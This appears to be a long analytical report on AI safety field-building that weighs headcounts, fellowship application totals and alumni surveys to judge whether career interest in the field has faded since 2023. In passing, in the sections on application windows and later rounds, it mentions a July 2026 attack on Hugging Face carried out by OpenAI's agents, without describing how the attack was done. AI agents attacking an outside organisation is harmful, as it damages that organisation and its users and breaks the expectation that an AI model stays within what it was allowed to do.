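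More organizations began in 2024 than in either of the two years before. Founders need time to find colleagues and money, so the 2024 number could still be a delayed effect of the attention peak. The 2025 number should be better evidence of whether interest lasted, and it is low. Seven organizations began in about nine months, which would be nine or ten in a full year, fewer than half as many as in 2024.

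McAleese thought the number of new organizations only appeared to level off because 2025 wasn't over. The larger reason is probably that new organizations are hard to find. His first count, in 2022, listed six technical organizations founded that year, while his 2025 table lists 14. If he missed the same share in 2025, about 12 new technical organizations had actually started by September, which is close to the pace of 2022 to 2024 or slightly above it.

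There is some direct evidence that McAleese missed some organizations. In November 2025 Kidd named six AI security start-ups as having launched that year, and five of them aren't in McAleese's table. Adding them would double his count of new technical organizations for 2025. The drop could therefore easily be false, though the table gives no evidence that 2025 was a better year than 2024.

The organizations also vary widely in size. The 15 technical organizations listed as starting in 2024 had 83 staff in 2025, and 29 of those worked at one company, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Several others had one or two people. Some entries are university research groups, whose starting year may only be the year a professor took up the subject.

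McAleese recorded three closures, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, and the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His table lists 25 staff across the three, fewer than a third of the number at technical organizations that started that year.

He probably also missed some closures beyond the three he recorded. He did not record closures of non-technical organizations, and Encultured AI, which he had counted in 2022, is missing from the later table without being marked as closed.

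### Government institutes and the gap in 2026

Some of the largest new employers are government bodies. McAleese guessed that the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had 75 people working on safety, 50 of them technical. That makes it the largest employer of technical safety staff in his table, ahead of Anthropic. He put the European AI Office at 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at 10. None of these is an official staff number.

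If those guesses are right, the three bodies employ about one in eight of the people in his tables. All three date from 2023 or 2024, and politicians decided how many posts to fund. Governments set them up in response to the peak in attention, so the growth they account for shows that ministers were concerned, not that more people wanted such jobs. The institutes have also outlasted that peak, much as Downs would have predicted.

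There appears to be no public headcount of the whole field for 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that four AI companies had about 373 safety staff, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. Her estimates ranged from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI.

Olson's numbers shouldn't be compared with McAleese's. He counted 25 safety staff at OpenAI in September 2025, and her figure for six months later is eight times as high. It is far more likely that she included kinds of work he left out, such as keeping products from giving harmful answers, than that the staff grew that much. Her estimate would be a useful baseline if someone repeated it the same way in 2027, but it can't show whether safety hiring has sped up or slowed down since 2025.

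### What became of BlueDot's 2022 participants

Programs that follow their alumni can directly count how many enter the field. BlueDot did this for the 342 people it had offered places on its 2022 alignment course. It judged from their application forms that 18 (about 5 percent) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it surveyed them and searched their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts, and found that 123 (36 percent) worked on safety roughly full time.

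BlueDot credits the course with few of those careers. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. Those 20 are about 6 percent of everyone it offered a place.

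All 342 applied before ChatGPT existed, so they were interested before the peak in attention, although the events of 2023 may have encouraged some of them and certainly created jobs for them. Their move into the field took up to two years. If people still take about as long, those who first became interested in the spring of 2023 would have shown up in headcounts mostly in 2024 and 2025.

The 105 new workers from a single course would also equal about a quarter of the entire field in 2022, which McAleese estimated at 400 people. BlueDot may have defined AI safety work generously, but so large a share is another reason to think McAleese's totals are low.

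No comparable follow-up of a later BlueDot course seems to be public. Without one, it is unclear whether people who signed up in 2024 or 2025 go on to safety jobs as often as those who signed up in 2022. That comparison would be one of the better tests of whether later participants were less serious.

### What became of MATS fellows

MATS claims a much higher conversion rate. In its autumn 2025 call, it said that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 worked on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded active start-ups in the field. MATS had about 450 alumni by then, or about 350 without the 98 fellows of summer 2025, and 80 percent of that smaller group is about 280 people.

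A 2024 survey gives the claim some support. MATS asked alumni of its first four rounds, which ran up to summer 2023, what they were doing. Of the 72 who replied, 78 percent worked on alignment, but only 49 percent had a job or internship in it. The other 29 percent did research on their own, which usually means living on grants or savings, and some of them may have been looking for a job.

The survey's response rate was 46 percent, which implies about 157 alumni in total. If none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment, the true share was 36 percent, and if all of them did, it was 90 percent. People who have left a field are less likely to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is probably below the 78 percent found among respondents, though not necessarily far below.

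A follow-up of the fellows MATS kept on after its winter 2023–24 round gives a lower figure. MATS found that within five months of finishing the extension, 61 percent were working on AI safety full time and another 22 percent were doing some work related to it. One would expect these fellows to do better than average, because MATS had chosen them for extra funding. But five months is a short time to find a job, and some of the 22 percent may have moved to full-time work later.

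The most recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 replies. In most cohorts, at least 90 percent of respondents reported working at an AI safety organization, according to the selection analysis by MATS (2026). MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer. The coding also looks doubtful, because all 11 respondents from summer 2024 were recorded as working at a safety organization and 91 percent of them as also working at a leading AI company. Many respondents had only just finished the program or were still on an extension.

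In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the only comparison across programs, Christopher Clay looked up 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA, and found that about 80 percent were still in AI safety. He calls this a rough indication because he worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of safety work. A third of the 647 came from MATS, and some were current participants, who counted as being in the field by default.

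These estimates of about 80 percent are probably all somewhat high, but they have hardly changed. The survey of people who took part up to summer 2023 gave 78 percent, and MATS gave 80 percent for everyone up to the end of 2024. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a later call, repeated the figure of about 80 percent without excluding recent graduates. If later fellows had cared less about AI risk, more of them should have moved into other work. There is no sign of that, although surveys that miss people who left the field would be slow to show it.

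The share of MATS fellows who go on to work in AI safety is weak evidence of the program's effect, because most applicants already want to work in the field and many fellows would have entered it without the program.

### People who leave

If the field grows by 25 percent a year and loses 5 percent of its staff, employers must hire 30 people for every 100 already there. If it grows at the same rate but loses 15 percent, they must hire 40. The second field has a morale problem that can't be seen from total headcount, which is the same in both cases. No public series appears to record how many people leave AI safety each year.

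The alumni data give a rough idea of how many people moved from safety to other AI work. Only one respondent to MATS's 2024 survey, or 1.4 percent, worked on making AI more capable. MATS later named three who had given that answer, two of them on pretraining teams at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. Clay found that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent of his sample, had joined leading AI companies outside their safety teams. People who make that move may still worry about AI, but they no longer work full time on safety.

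Departures from a particular team are easier to observe than departures from the field, but they say less about whether people stopped doing safety work. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, joined Anthropic that month to do similar research, so he left OpenAI but not the field. Likewise, the 25 people affected by the closures in McAleese's table may all have found other safety jobs.

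### Why jobs grow more slowly than applications

Kidd estimated that the number of researchers taking up work in the field grows 1.25 times a year, while applications to MATS grow 1.8 times. If both rates held for three years, applications would rise nearly sixfold while the number of new researchers would roughly double. The number of applications per new researcher would therefore roughly triple.

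Kidd's growth figure of 1.25 is close to McAleese's growth rates for technical staff, but the two may not be independent, because McAleese thanks Kidd for sharing data. It is also close to the growth of MATS's summer cohorts, which averaged 28 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. If about 80 percent of the fellows in each cohort go on to safety work, the number of MATS alumni entering the field would grow at the same rate as the cohorts, regardless of what happened in the rest of the field.

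Not every program can have a conversion rate as high as 80 percent. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were on course to complete research fellowships in 2026. If 80 percent of the lower number found full-time safety work, the field would gain 1,600 people in one year, more than the 1,100 McAleese counted in September 2025. If the field grew by 25 percent, it would add only about 275 jobs. McAleese's total may well be too low, and some people take two fellowships, but those factors probably don't explain the whole difference, which suggests that many fellows don't get a job in the field, or at least not soon.

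Employers' accounts suggest that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others is limiting hiring, rather than a lack of candidates. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They said that each supervisor can guide only a few newcomers before the quality of the work suffers, so organizations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. The few governance organizations in the sample mainly had trouble finding candidates who had worked in government.

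A bad hire does more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. That favors people who have already worked with such a researcher, often in a fellowship, and makes it hard for qualified newcomers without connections to get hired. Some large organizations had room for more researchers, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. AI companies also tend to use existing staff for the engineering work of putting safety methods into their products.

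When supervisors are scarce, the number of people who start jobs depends on how many the field can absorb, and a rise or fall in interest mainly changes how long the others wait. Headcount growth, whether fast or slow, is therefore poor evidence of whether interest grew or faded.

The interviews also suggest that AI coding tools could separately weaken junior hiring. Senior engineers get much more out of these tools than junior ones, who more often accept bad code without noticing. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for routine technical work and more people who can judge which research is worth doing.

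## The series compared, and set against the dates of model releases

Many programs take applications months before they start, so the table below sorts application figures by when people applied. For example, AI Safety Camp recruits in the autumn for a January start, so its 2025 edition appears under 2024. The last three rows count people who took part, by the year they did so. A blank cell doesn't mean the program has no figure for that year.

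| Program | What is counted | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer | Applications, as MATS's analysis gives them | +157% | +23% | +52% |
| MATS, summer | First-stage applications (2025 estimated) | | +87% | −3% |
| MATS, winter | Completed applications | +105% | +48% | |
| SPAR, spring | Applications (2025 estimated) | | | about +220% |
| SPAR, autumn | Applications (2025 estimated) | | | about +300% |
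| AI Safety Camp | Applications to join a team | +65% to +82% | | |
| GovAI | Applications | +1,348% | +86% | |
| GovAI | Fellows | +50% | +125% | +23% (planned) |
| MATS, summer | Fellows | | | +22% |
| BlueDot Impact | People trained (partly estimated) | +144% | about −9% | about +125%, to November |

The table omits Anthropic's fellowship because there is only one figure for it, and that figure is second-hand. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) repeats an estimate from May 2026 of more than 2,000 applications, with about 1.6 percent accepted.

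### Growth since 2023, and the slower year

In all four series of application figures that go back to 2023, the latest figure is well above the first. It is nearly five times the first for MATS's summer rounds, three times for its winter rounds, 27 times for GovAI and 1.8 times for AI Safety Camp. Applications to these programs did not fall back to their level during the attention peak.

The evidence is limited, though. Two of the four series come from MATS, and only MATS's summer series reaches 2026. AI Safety Camp's latest figure is from late 2024, so its applications could have dropped since then.

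Growth seems to have slowed in 2025. MATS applications rose less than the year before in both seasons, GovAI's average per round rose by only 24 percent, and BlueDot trained no more people than in 2024. For BlueDot, at least, the cause was probably not a lack of interest. In September 2025, Kidd cited Josh Landes's figure that applications to BlueDot were growing by a factor of 4.7 a year (*Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, 2025). Neither gave a count or a period, and BlueDot's new courses were shorter and so easier to commit to. But if the figure is even roughly right, BlueDot had many more applicants in 2025 without training more people.

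It is unclear whether MATS applications grew more slowly in 2025 or 2026, because the summer 2025 total probably leaves out people who didn't finish applying. If first-stage applications are counted in all three summers, they grew in 2025 but hardly at all in 2026.

A few days before the January 2026 deadline, MATS told applicants that it had shortened the application that year and that most people finished in one to two hours. A shorter application should attract more people, so extra work is unlikely to have held the 2026 total down. If the number of first-stage applications stayed flat, interest in MATS may have dipped slightly.

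In 2026, SPAR's applications at least tripled in each season, and BlueDot trained about twice as many people by November as in all of 2025. Some of BlueDot's increase may be due to late updates of its totals.

Two figures about people further into AI safety careers look weaker. McAleese's tables list 7 organizations founded in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 16 in all of 2023, though he probably missed many of the newest. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* reports that 75 percent of MATS alumni who finished before 2026 are working in AI safety or security, down from the 80 percent MATS had reported for those who finished before 2025.

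If the share among the older alumni is still 80 percent, it must be below 75 percent among those who finished in 2025. The 2025 alumni may have cared less about the field, but they also had less time to find a job and faced more competition for each one.

### Application windows and releases

As a check for habituation, the next table lists rounds with a known or likely date beside some of the major releases and events in the months before them.

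| Round | Applications closed | Releases and events before or during the window | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS summer 2023 | opened April 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 461 |
| MATS summer 2024 | April 7, 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 | 1,184 |
| SPAR spring 2025 | January 8, 2025 | OpenAI's o1; announcement of o3 | about 750 |
| MATS summer 2025 | April 18, 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,454 (about 2,280 at the first stage) |
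| SPAR autumn 2025 | August 20, 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 | about 1,500 |
| SPAR spring 2026 | January 14, 2026 | Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 2,400 |
| MATS summer 2026 | January 18, 2026 | Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2,210 |
| MATS autumn 2026 | June 7, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos | |
| SPAR autumn 2026 | probably August 2026 | Claude Mythos, the Hugging Face attack | 6,000 |
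| MATS winter 2027 | September 6, 2026 | the Hugging Face attack | |

The choice of releases is a matter of judgment, because there is no agreed measure of how alarming a release is to people who might change career. Companies released many other models in these years, and someone who thought DeepSeek's R1 was a bigger shock than GPT-5 would expect a different pattern of responses.

SPAR's totals are the closest together in time. From one round to the next, applications rose by about 750, then 900, then 3,600 (100, 60 and 150 percent). The increase was larger each time, whereas the totals would have fallen if each release had drawn fewer people than the last and nothing else had changed. However, the first two totals are estimates. Kairos was also adding projects and reaching more people, so the number who would have applied without any release was probably growing too.

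MATS's summer totals rose by 723, 270 and then 756 people a year, which looks like a weak response followed by a strong one. If one counts first-stage applications for 2024 to 2026 instead, the changes are a rise of 760, a rise of about 1,060 and a fall of about 70, which looks like a response that grew and then disappeared. The choice of which forms to count therefore affects any test of habituation, because such a test depends on the order of the rises.

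### Two programs in the same five weeks

The clearest comparison is between SPAR's spring 2026 round and MATS's summer 2026 round. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* gives December 17, 2025 as the opening date for mentees, and SPAR closed the round on January 14. MATS took general applications from December 16 to January 18, so applicants to either program had seen the same models and read the same news.

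SPAR received more than three times as many applications as a year earlier. Applications to MATS had grown by at most 52 percent since the previous summer's round, which closed nine months before, and may not have grown at all.

If a release had a fixed effect on interest in AI safety, the changes at the two programs should have been more similar. The difference must come largely from the programs or the kinds of people who apply to them. For example, SPAR is part-time and remote and admits far more people than MATS, which requires three months of full-time work. So even a 50 percent change at a single program could easily have little to do with the latest model.

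A reader could conclude from MATS's first-stage totals alone that people had become used to new models by January 2026, or from SPAR's alone that they were more alarmed than ever.

### Why the windows are too far apart

SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* listed applications as closed on January 8, 2025, with the next round later in the year. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20. Anyone alarmed by the release could have applied to MATS by April, but had to wait until July 27 to apply to SPAR.

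By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, while applications were still open. SPAR's total for that round therefore includes people who responded to R1, Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5, as well as people who would have applied anyway, and it can't be used to work out how many applied for each reason.

GPT-5's release could allow a better test. According to SPAR, applications were open from July 27 to August 20, which covers the 11 days before GPT-5 came out on August 7 and about two weeks afterward. If Kairos still has the date of each application, it could check whether the daily number jumped on the day of the release.

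It would have to allow for the rush before a deadline, since applications tend to arrive late in any round. One way would be to compare those two weeks with the last two weeks of a round in which no major model appeared. Several such comparisons, with releases from different years, would come much closer to measuring habituation than the totals in the table do. They would still cover only people who reacted within days.

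### How long people take to respond

Most people probably don't react that fast. They may want to take a course, finish a degree or save some money first. BlueDot's 2022 participants took up to two years to move into safety jobs, so a person who applied to MATS in April 2025 may have been responding to GPT-4.

Delays like this can hide habituation for years. In the invented example below, model releases persuade 1,000 people to change career in 2023, then 600, 400 and 200 in the following three years. Of each group, 20 percent apply in the same year, 50 percent the next year and 30 percent the year after.

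| Year | People persuaded that year | From this year's group | From last year's | From two years before | Total applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 200 | | | 200 |
| 2024 | 600 | 120 | 500 | | 620 |
| 2025 | 400 | 80 | 300 | 300 | 680 |
| 2026 | 200 | 40 | 200 | 180 | 420 |

Applications more than triple in 2024, rise again in 2025 and fall only in 2026, although the response to new releases shrinks throughout. If real delays are about this long, high totals in 2024 and 2025 are compatible with strong habituation, and the figures for 2026 matter most.

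SPAR's 2026 figures are hard to reconcile with such a drop, because applications kept rising, and rose faster in autumn than in spring. MATS's figures fit it better, at least by the first-stage count. If the delays were longer, the drop would come even later.

Repeat applications add to the delay. About 26 percent of MATS's applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, but the form didn't ask when. MATS notes that it doesn't know which earlier round they came from, so the data don't distinguish someone who first applied in 2023 from someone who first applied in the autumn of 2025.

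### What people say drew them in

A survey could avoid much of this guesswork by asking applicants when and why they first became concerned about AI. If most 2026 applicants named an event from 2023, the recent growth would be a late effect of that year's peak in attention, whereas if most named something from the past year, new developments would still be bringing people in.

No published survey seems to ask both questions. MATS came close with its summer 2026 form, which asked applicants how long they had been involved with AI safety. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* uses answers from 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants but doesn't break them down by length of involvement. The analysis extracted the durations automatically and dropped long written answers, so some of the other 968 applicants may have answered the question too.

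MATS used the answers only to see whether longer involvement helped people get in, and found that it did, slightly. In a random pair of one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant had been involved longer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A count of applicants involved for less than one year, one to two years, and more than two years would be far more useful here, though it wouldn't show what had drawn them in.

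The form also asked applicants to put several risks from AI in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched MATS's own ordering. The lowest-scoring fifth of applicants averaged 40.5 and the highest-scoring fifth averaged 94.8. Mentors ranked 3.8 percent of the lowest fifth and 15.1 percent of the highest.

The score roughly measures whether applicants share the program's concerns, although someone could also score well by having read the usual material. One round can't show a trend, but if MATS asks the same question every year, falling scores would suggest that more people were applying for other reasons.

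An older survey covered what persuaded people about AI risk, but apparently not when. A comment under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* says 70 people answered detailed questions about arguments for AI risk, "basically, 'what converted you'". The commenter offered to share the results only privately. Knowing which argument persuaded someone wouldn't show whether a new model had prompted them to look for it.

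The most direct evidence remains Kairos's report that many people name a recent event, such as Claude Mythos or the Hugging Face attack. Kairos hasn't published how many do, or how many gave a similar answer in earlier years.

In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a mathematics and computer science graduate who got into the autumn 2026 round says they applied because they were interested in AI safety and wanted a faster way into the field than a master's degree. They had already been rejected by OpenAI's fellowship and by Astra, a five-month fellowship in Berkeley. They then spent 35 to 40 hours on the MATS application and gave up a place on a master's course to attend. They don't credit any model or incident, so the account doesn't help link their application to a particular release.

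### Rounds after the July 2026 attack

If people had grown used to AI news, an event as unusual as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have revived their interest. Several programs took applications soon after the attack.

| Program | Applications closed | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| MATS winter 2027 | September 6, 2026 | |
| ERA winter 2027 | September 13, 2026 | |
| LASR Labs winter 2027 | September 20, 2026 | |
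| MATS Residency | October 31, 2026 | |

None of these programs appears to have published its number of applicants yet. MATS's round would be the easiest to interpret, because there are three earlier winters to compare it with. If applications grew by 48 percent, as they did the winter before, there would be about 1,900. A total far above that would suggest a response to the attack or to the summer's other news, though the higher stipend and the new autumn round could also affect the number.

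The others would be harder to use. The MATS Residency is new, so it has no earlier round for comparison, and it offers a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 to researchers with their own long-term plans. ERA gave the July attack as a reason to work on AI risk in its call for applicants. If its applications rose, some people may have been responding to the attack itself, and others to an advertisement that was more persuasive because it mentioned the attack.

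SPAR's autumn 2026 round may be the only one with a published total that opened after the attack. If Kairos kept to the previous year's calendar, applications opened in late July and closed in late August, so all 6,000 people applied after the attack. The rise from 2,400 is the largest in SPAR's short series.

However, Claude Mythos came out between the same two rounds as the attack, so their effects can't be separated using the total. A jump after the attack also wouldn't by itself show that ordinary releases had regained their effect.

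Two more programs with figures from 2023 were due to recruit in November 2026. According to cleverhack, GovAI was taking applications for its summer fellowships until November 22, and AI Safety Camp planned to take team applications from November 13 to 29. AI Safety Camp's total could be compared directly with the 222 people who applied just after the first wave of alarm and the 405 who applied a year later.

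## Other explanations for the growth in applications

Someone can apply to an AI safety program without being more worried about AI than they were in 2022. They may want a job at an AI company, or a chatbot may have made the form quick to fill in. Most of these explanations are surely true of some applicants, but it is harder to tell how much of the growth each could account for.

### More places, money and advertising

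New mentors can attract new applicants. Between the summers of 2023 and 2026, the number of mentors at MATS grew almost sevenfold and applications grew almost fivefold, so new mentors could in principle explain all of the growth in applications. But some of the mentors probably came because of the applicants.

SPAR and AI Safety Camp allow a tighter estimate of how much new projects contributed. If the number of applicants per project had stayed constant, new projects would explain at most about a third of SPAR's rise in applications in autumn 2026, and about 50 of the 183 extra applications AI Safety Camp received for its 2025 edition.

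Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors, that MATS had only just started advertising. It had sponsored NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and several shows. But MATS had also promoted its summer 2023 round on YouTube and TikTok. Even if advertising caused the entire increase between the summers of 2025 and 2026, applications had already tripled from 461 in summer 2023 to 1,454 in summer 2025.

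Kidd guessed that marketing was behind the rapid growth in BlueDot's applications. In mid-2024, BlueDot paid LinkedIn £76 per application. At that price, £100,000 would buy about 1,300 applications, as many as MATS received for winter 2026. The price would probably rise with volume, and BlueDot accepted few of the people who came this way. But BlueDot has raised $71 million, so an extra thousand applications may reflect its budget more than public concern.

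### Stipends and well-paid jobs

Stipends can't explain much of the growth. MATS paid $40 an hour in summer 2023, or about $6,900 a month at 40 hours a week, and by 2026 it paid $5,000 a month. Its applications rose nearly fivefold while pay fell by more than a quarter. SPAR pays mentees nothing, and its applications at least tripled in a year.

The jobs that follow a fellowship are a stronger incentive to apply. Kidd said leading AI companies pay safety researchers as much as other researchers, and that a junior software engineer there might earn around $350,000 a year. He thought METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, paid more than $300,000 for most roles, and that research scientists at the nonprofit FAR AI earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000.

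But high pay is not new. Kidd put pay for someone joining one of these companies a couple of years earlier at about $370,000. The number of openings has changed more. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. Anthropic's fellowship, which now has tracks outside safety, has also become a direct way into the company.

Application totals alone don't show how much of MATS's growth came from people seeking jobs at AI companies. In summer 2026, 1,683 of its 2,203 applicants chose the empirical track, which is closest to what those companies hire for. The other 520 slightly outnumber everyone who applied in summer 2023. Job seekers would therefore account for nearly all of the growth if every empirical applicant in 2026 wanted a company job and nobody in 2023 did, but both assumptions are far too extreme.

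Pay explains the growth in applications to other programs less well. Joining an AI Safety Camp project on restricting AI development would be an unusual way to prepare for a job at an AI company. Kairos also reports that people are leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain, and many of them will take a pay cut.

People can also apply both because they worry about AI and because they want a good career. An engineer who is frightened by AI may apply only once the field pays enough to support a family, and would then look in the data like someone who applied only for career reasons.

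### A weak market for junior technical workers

If companies hire fewer new programmers, a three-month stipend and a reference from a known researcher become more attractive. The median MATS fellow is 27, according to Kidd, so many applicants are probably looking for a first or second job.

A weak job market for junior workers should mainly increase applications from new graduates, but the number of MATS applicants at bachelor's level hardly changed between the summers of 2024 and 2025. Even if applicants at master's level count as junior workers, a weak market could explain only about 40 percent of that year's growth, unless people with doctorates were also struggling to find work.

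The explanation fits 2026 better. At least 770 applicants that summer were at bachelor's level, about 250 more than a year earlier, although part of that difference comes from counting people who didn't get past the first stage.

MATS reports that the share of applicants enrolled at a university has stayed within a fairly narrow range. An influx of unemployed graduates should have lowered that share. But the analysis gives no figures for it, and its summary of applicants' education was wrong, so this is weak evidence. A better test would be to ask applicants whether they had a job when they applied, and compare their answers with software hiring over the same years.

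### One person applying to several programs

People who apply to several programs inflate any total across programs, and they can also inflate the figures of a single program. Suppose 1,000 people are interested in AI safety and there are ten equally popular programs. If each person goes from applying to two programs to applying to five, the average program's applications rise from 200 to 500, although nobody new has become interested.

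People do apply widely. Yeedrag applied to seven programs, and Kidd advised listeners who wanted to get into MATS to also try Pivotal, ERA, LASR Labs, SPAR, ARENA and others. There are more programs than in 2023, and the growing competition for places gives people a reason to apply to more of them.

People applying to several programs can explain only some of the growth, because one program's applicants are nearly all different people. MATS, GovAI and AI Safety Camp together received about 1,800 applications in 2023. SPAR alone had 6,000 applicants in autumn 2026. Even if nobody applied twice in 2023 and everyone who applied anywhere in 2026 also applied to SPAR, the number of people applying would have more than tripled. The true increase could be smaller, since the 1,800 leaves out programs with no published total for 2023, including SPAR's own student-run rounds.

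About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, but that figure doesn't measure overlap between programs. To measure that, organizers would have to compare their applicant lists. They could do so without exchanging names by converting each email address into a code and counting the matches.

### Applications written with chatbots

Language models make it easier to apply, so people with only a slight interest may now apply. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* checked applicants' written answers from summer 2026 with Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Of 2,104 applicants with enough text to check, 772 (37 percent) had at least one answer that Pangram scored as almost certainly AI-written.

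| Answer | Number checked | Scored as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the applicant's top three AI risks | 1,977 | 22% |
| Writing samples | 378 and 307 | 7% and 12% |
| Empirical track questions | 516 and 1,072 | 38% and 33% |
| Policy and strategy track questions | 116 and 291 | 42% and 44% |
| Technical governance track questions | 111 and 236 | 51% and 51% |

Detectors make mistakes, and MATS warns that they may wrongly flag people who wrote their own answers in a second language and polished them with software. There are no figures for earlier rounds, so it is unclear whether the share has grown.

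If none of the 772 would have applied without a chatbot, about 1,430 applicants would remain. That is almost exactly the total for summer 2025, so easier writing could explain all of the last year's rise as MATS's analysis counts it. It couldn't explain the longer rise, because 1,430 is still three times the 461 applicants in summer 2023 and 21 percent more than the total for summer 2024. Presumably most of the 772 would have applied anyway, with more effort.

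Pangram flagged as AI-written 430 applicants' explanations of which AI risks worried them most. Mentors ranked 5.1 percent of these applicants, compared with 9.7 percent of those whose explanations Pangram scored as human-written. The flagged applicants may have been less serious, or weaker writers. A bigger problem is that a chatbot may have written the reasons they gave, which makes application forms weaker evidence of why people apply.

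Other fields have the same problem. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* describes bans on such applications by science funders, including the US National Institutes of Health in July 2025. Wilsdon and Rees, quoted in the article, think these bans are impossible to enforce. With AI assistance, a program can receive far more applications without its subject becoming more popular. Chatbots may also be one reason for the lower quality that Kairos has noticed at SPAR.

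### A general boom in AI

AI attracts more students, money and workers than it did in 2022, and safety may be getting only its usual share of them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students. Students may choose safety because they worry about it or because the topic is popular.

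A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable grows by 30 to 40 percent a year, faster than the number of technical safety staff. Safety's share of the AI workforce may therefore be falling even while more people want to work in safety every year. A falling share matters a lot if safety research has to keep pace with AI companies, but it can happen without anyone losing interest in safety.

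The same estimate roughly indicates how much of the growth the boom explains. If MATS applications had grown by 30 to 40 percent a year from summer 2023, there would have been about 1,000 to 1,270 in summer 2026, but there were 2,210. On that assumption, the boom explains between a third and a half of the increase. If the 2026 figure includes only the 804 people who reached the third stage, who are the closest match to 2023 applicants, the boom would explain all of the increase.

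Staff numbers are a poor measure of how many people want AI jobs, though. In AI safety, applications have grown much faster than staff, and the same may be true in the rest of AI. A better comparison would be applications to machine learning doctorates, or to AI companies' training programs that don't cover safety. If those also rose fivefold after 2023, the growth in MATS applications would be weak evidence that concern about AI safety had grown.

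### The dispute over what MATS fellows believe

In a November 2025 forum post, Kidd argued that the field gives too little status to people who found organizations. He also dismissed the worry that rapid growth would lower the field's quality, arguing that selective programs such as MATS could keep their standards high. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied that the median MATS participant had got worse over the last few rounds. He said half the participants couldn't really explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

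Kidd said this was wrong in his experience. Ratings by mentors, coding test scores and job placements had all improved, he said, and the acceptance rate had fallen sharply. He did agree that fellows now spend more time on machine learning experiments and less on strategy papers than they did three years earlier. More and more mentors mainly want people who can carry out research, which he thinks is good. MATS had run strategy workshops, but few fellows took much part.

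Habryka was not persuaded. He expected the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to get in for the wrong reasons. He thought ratings had gone up because the newer mentors wanted only machine learning skill. He also pointed out that the best-paid jobs attract the most applicants.

MATS's own analysis doesn't fully support either of them. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four rounds from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, so higher scores don't mean better fellows. Mentors may also judge fellows against others in the same round, which would hide a slow change in quality. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* warns that every available measure of quality is indirect and that the instruments changed between rounds.

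One person who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 gave a more mixed account, saying that a few fellows in 2025 seemed never to have thought about existential risk but most were very concerned. This participant guessed that people who had cared about AI safety for years had mostly applied to the early rounds, so the later, larger rounds had a smaller proportion of them. If so, the proportion fell because of depletion rather than habituation, since it could fall without any of those people losing interest.

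If Habryka is right, the totals overstate concern about AI risk, perhaps by a lot. Taken literally, his claim would mean that about 49 of the 98 fellows in summer 2025 understood the case for existential risk. That would be fewer than in summer 2023 if all 60 fellows understood it then. But if only half of the 2,210 applicants in 2026 were concerned about AI risk, that would still be about 1,100 people, more than twice the total number who applied in summer 2023. Even if every applicant in 2023 was concerned, the number of concerned applicants would have fallen only if their share in 2026 was below 21 percent.

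If Kidd is right, what fellows know about strategy mostly reflects what mentors select for, so it is weak evidence about what applicants think. But if mentors care mainly about research skill, a good engineer with no interest in AI risk has a fair chance of getting in, and more such engineers may apply as word of that spreads.

Chris Ackerman argued in a memo for filtering fellows more aggressively on their commitment to AI safety, and MATS made the question part of its planning for autumn 2026. The number of safety courses, programs and organizations in an applicant's past was almost useless for predicting whom mentors would rank.

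### Advice to change career

How many people apply also depends on how strongly others encourage them. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, a forum post from October 2025, argues that nobody knows whether career advisers are sending too many people into the field. It models Alice, a software engineer who donates about a tenth of her income and has saved enough for six months of job hunting. In the model, she should try to switch if her chance of success per application is high enough to justify the lost income and donations.

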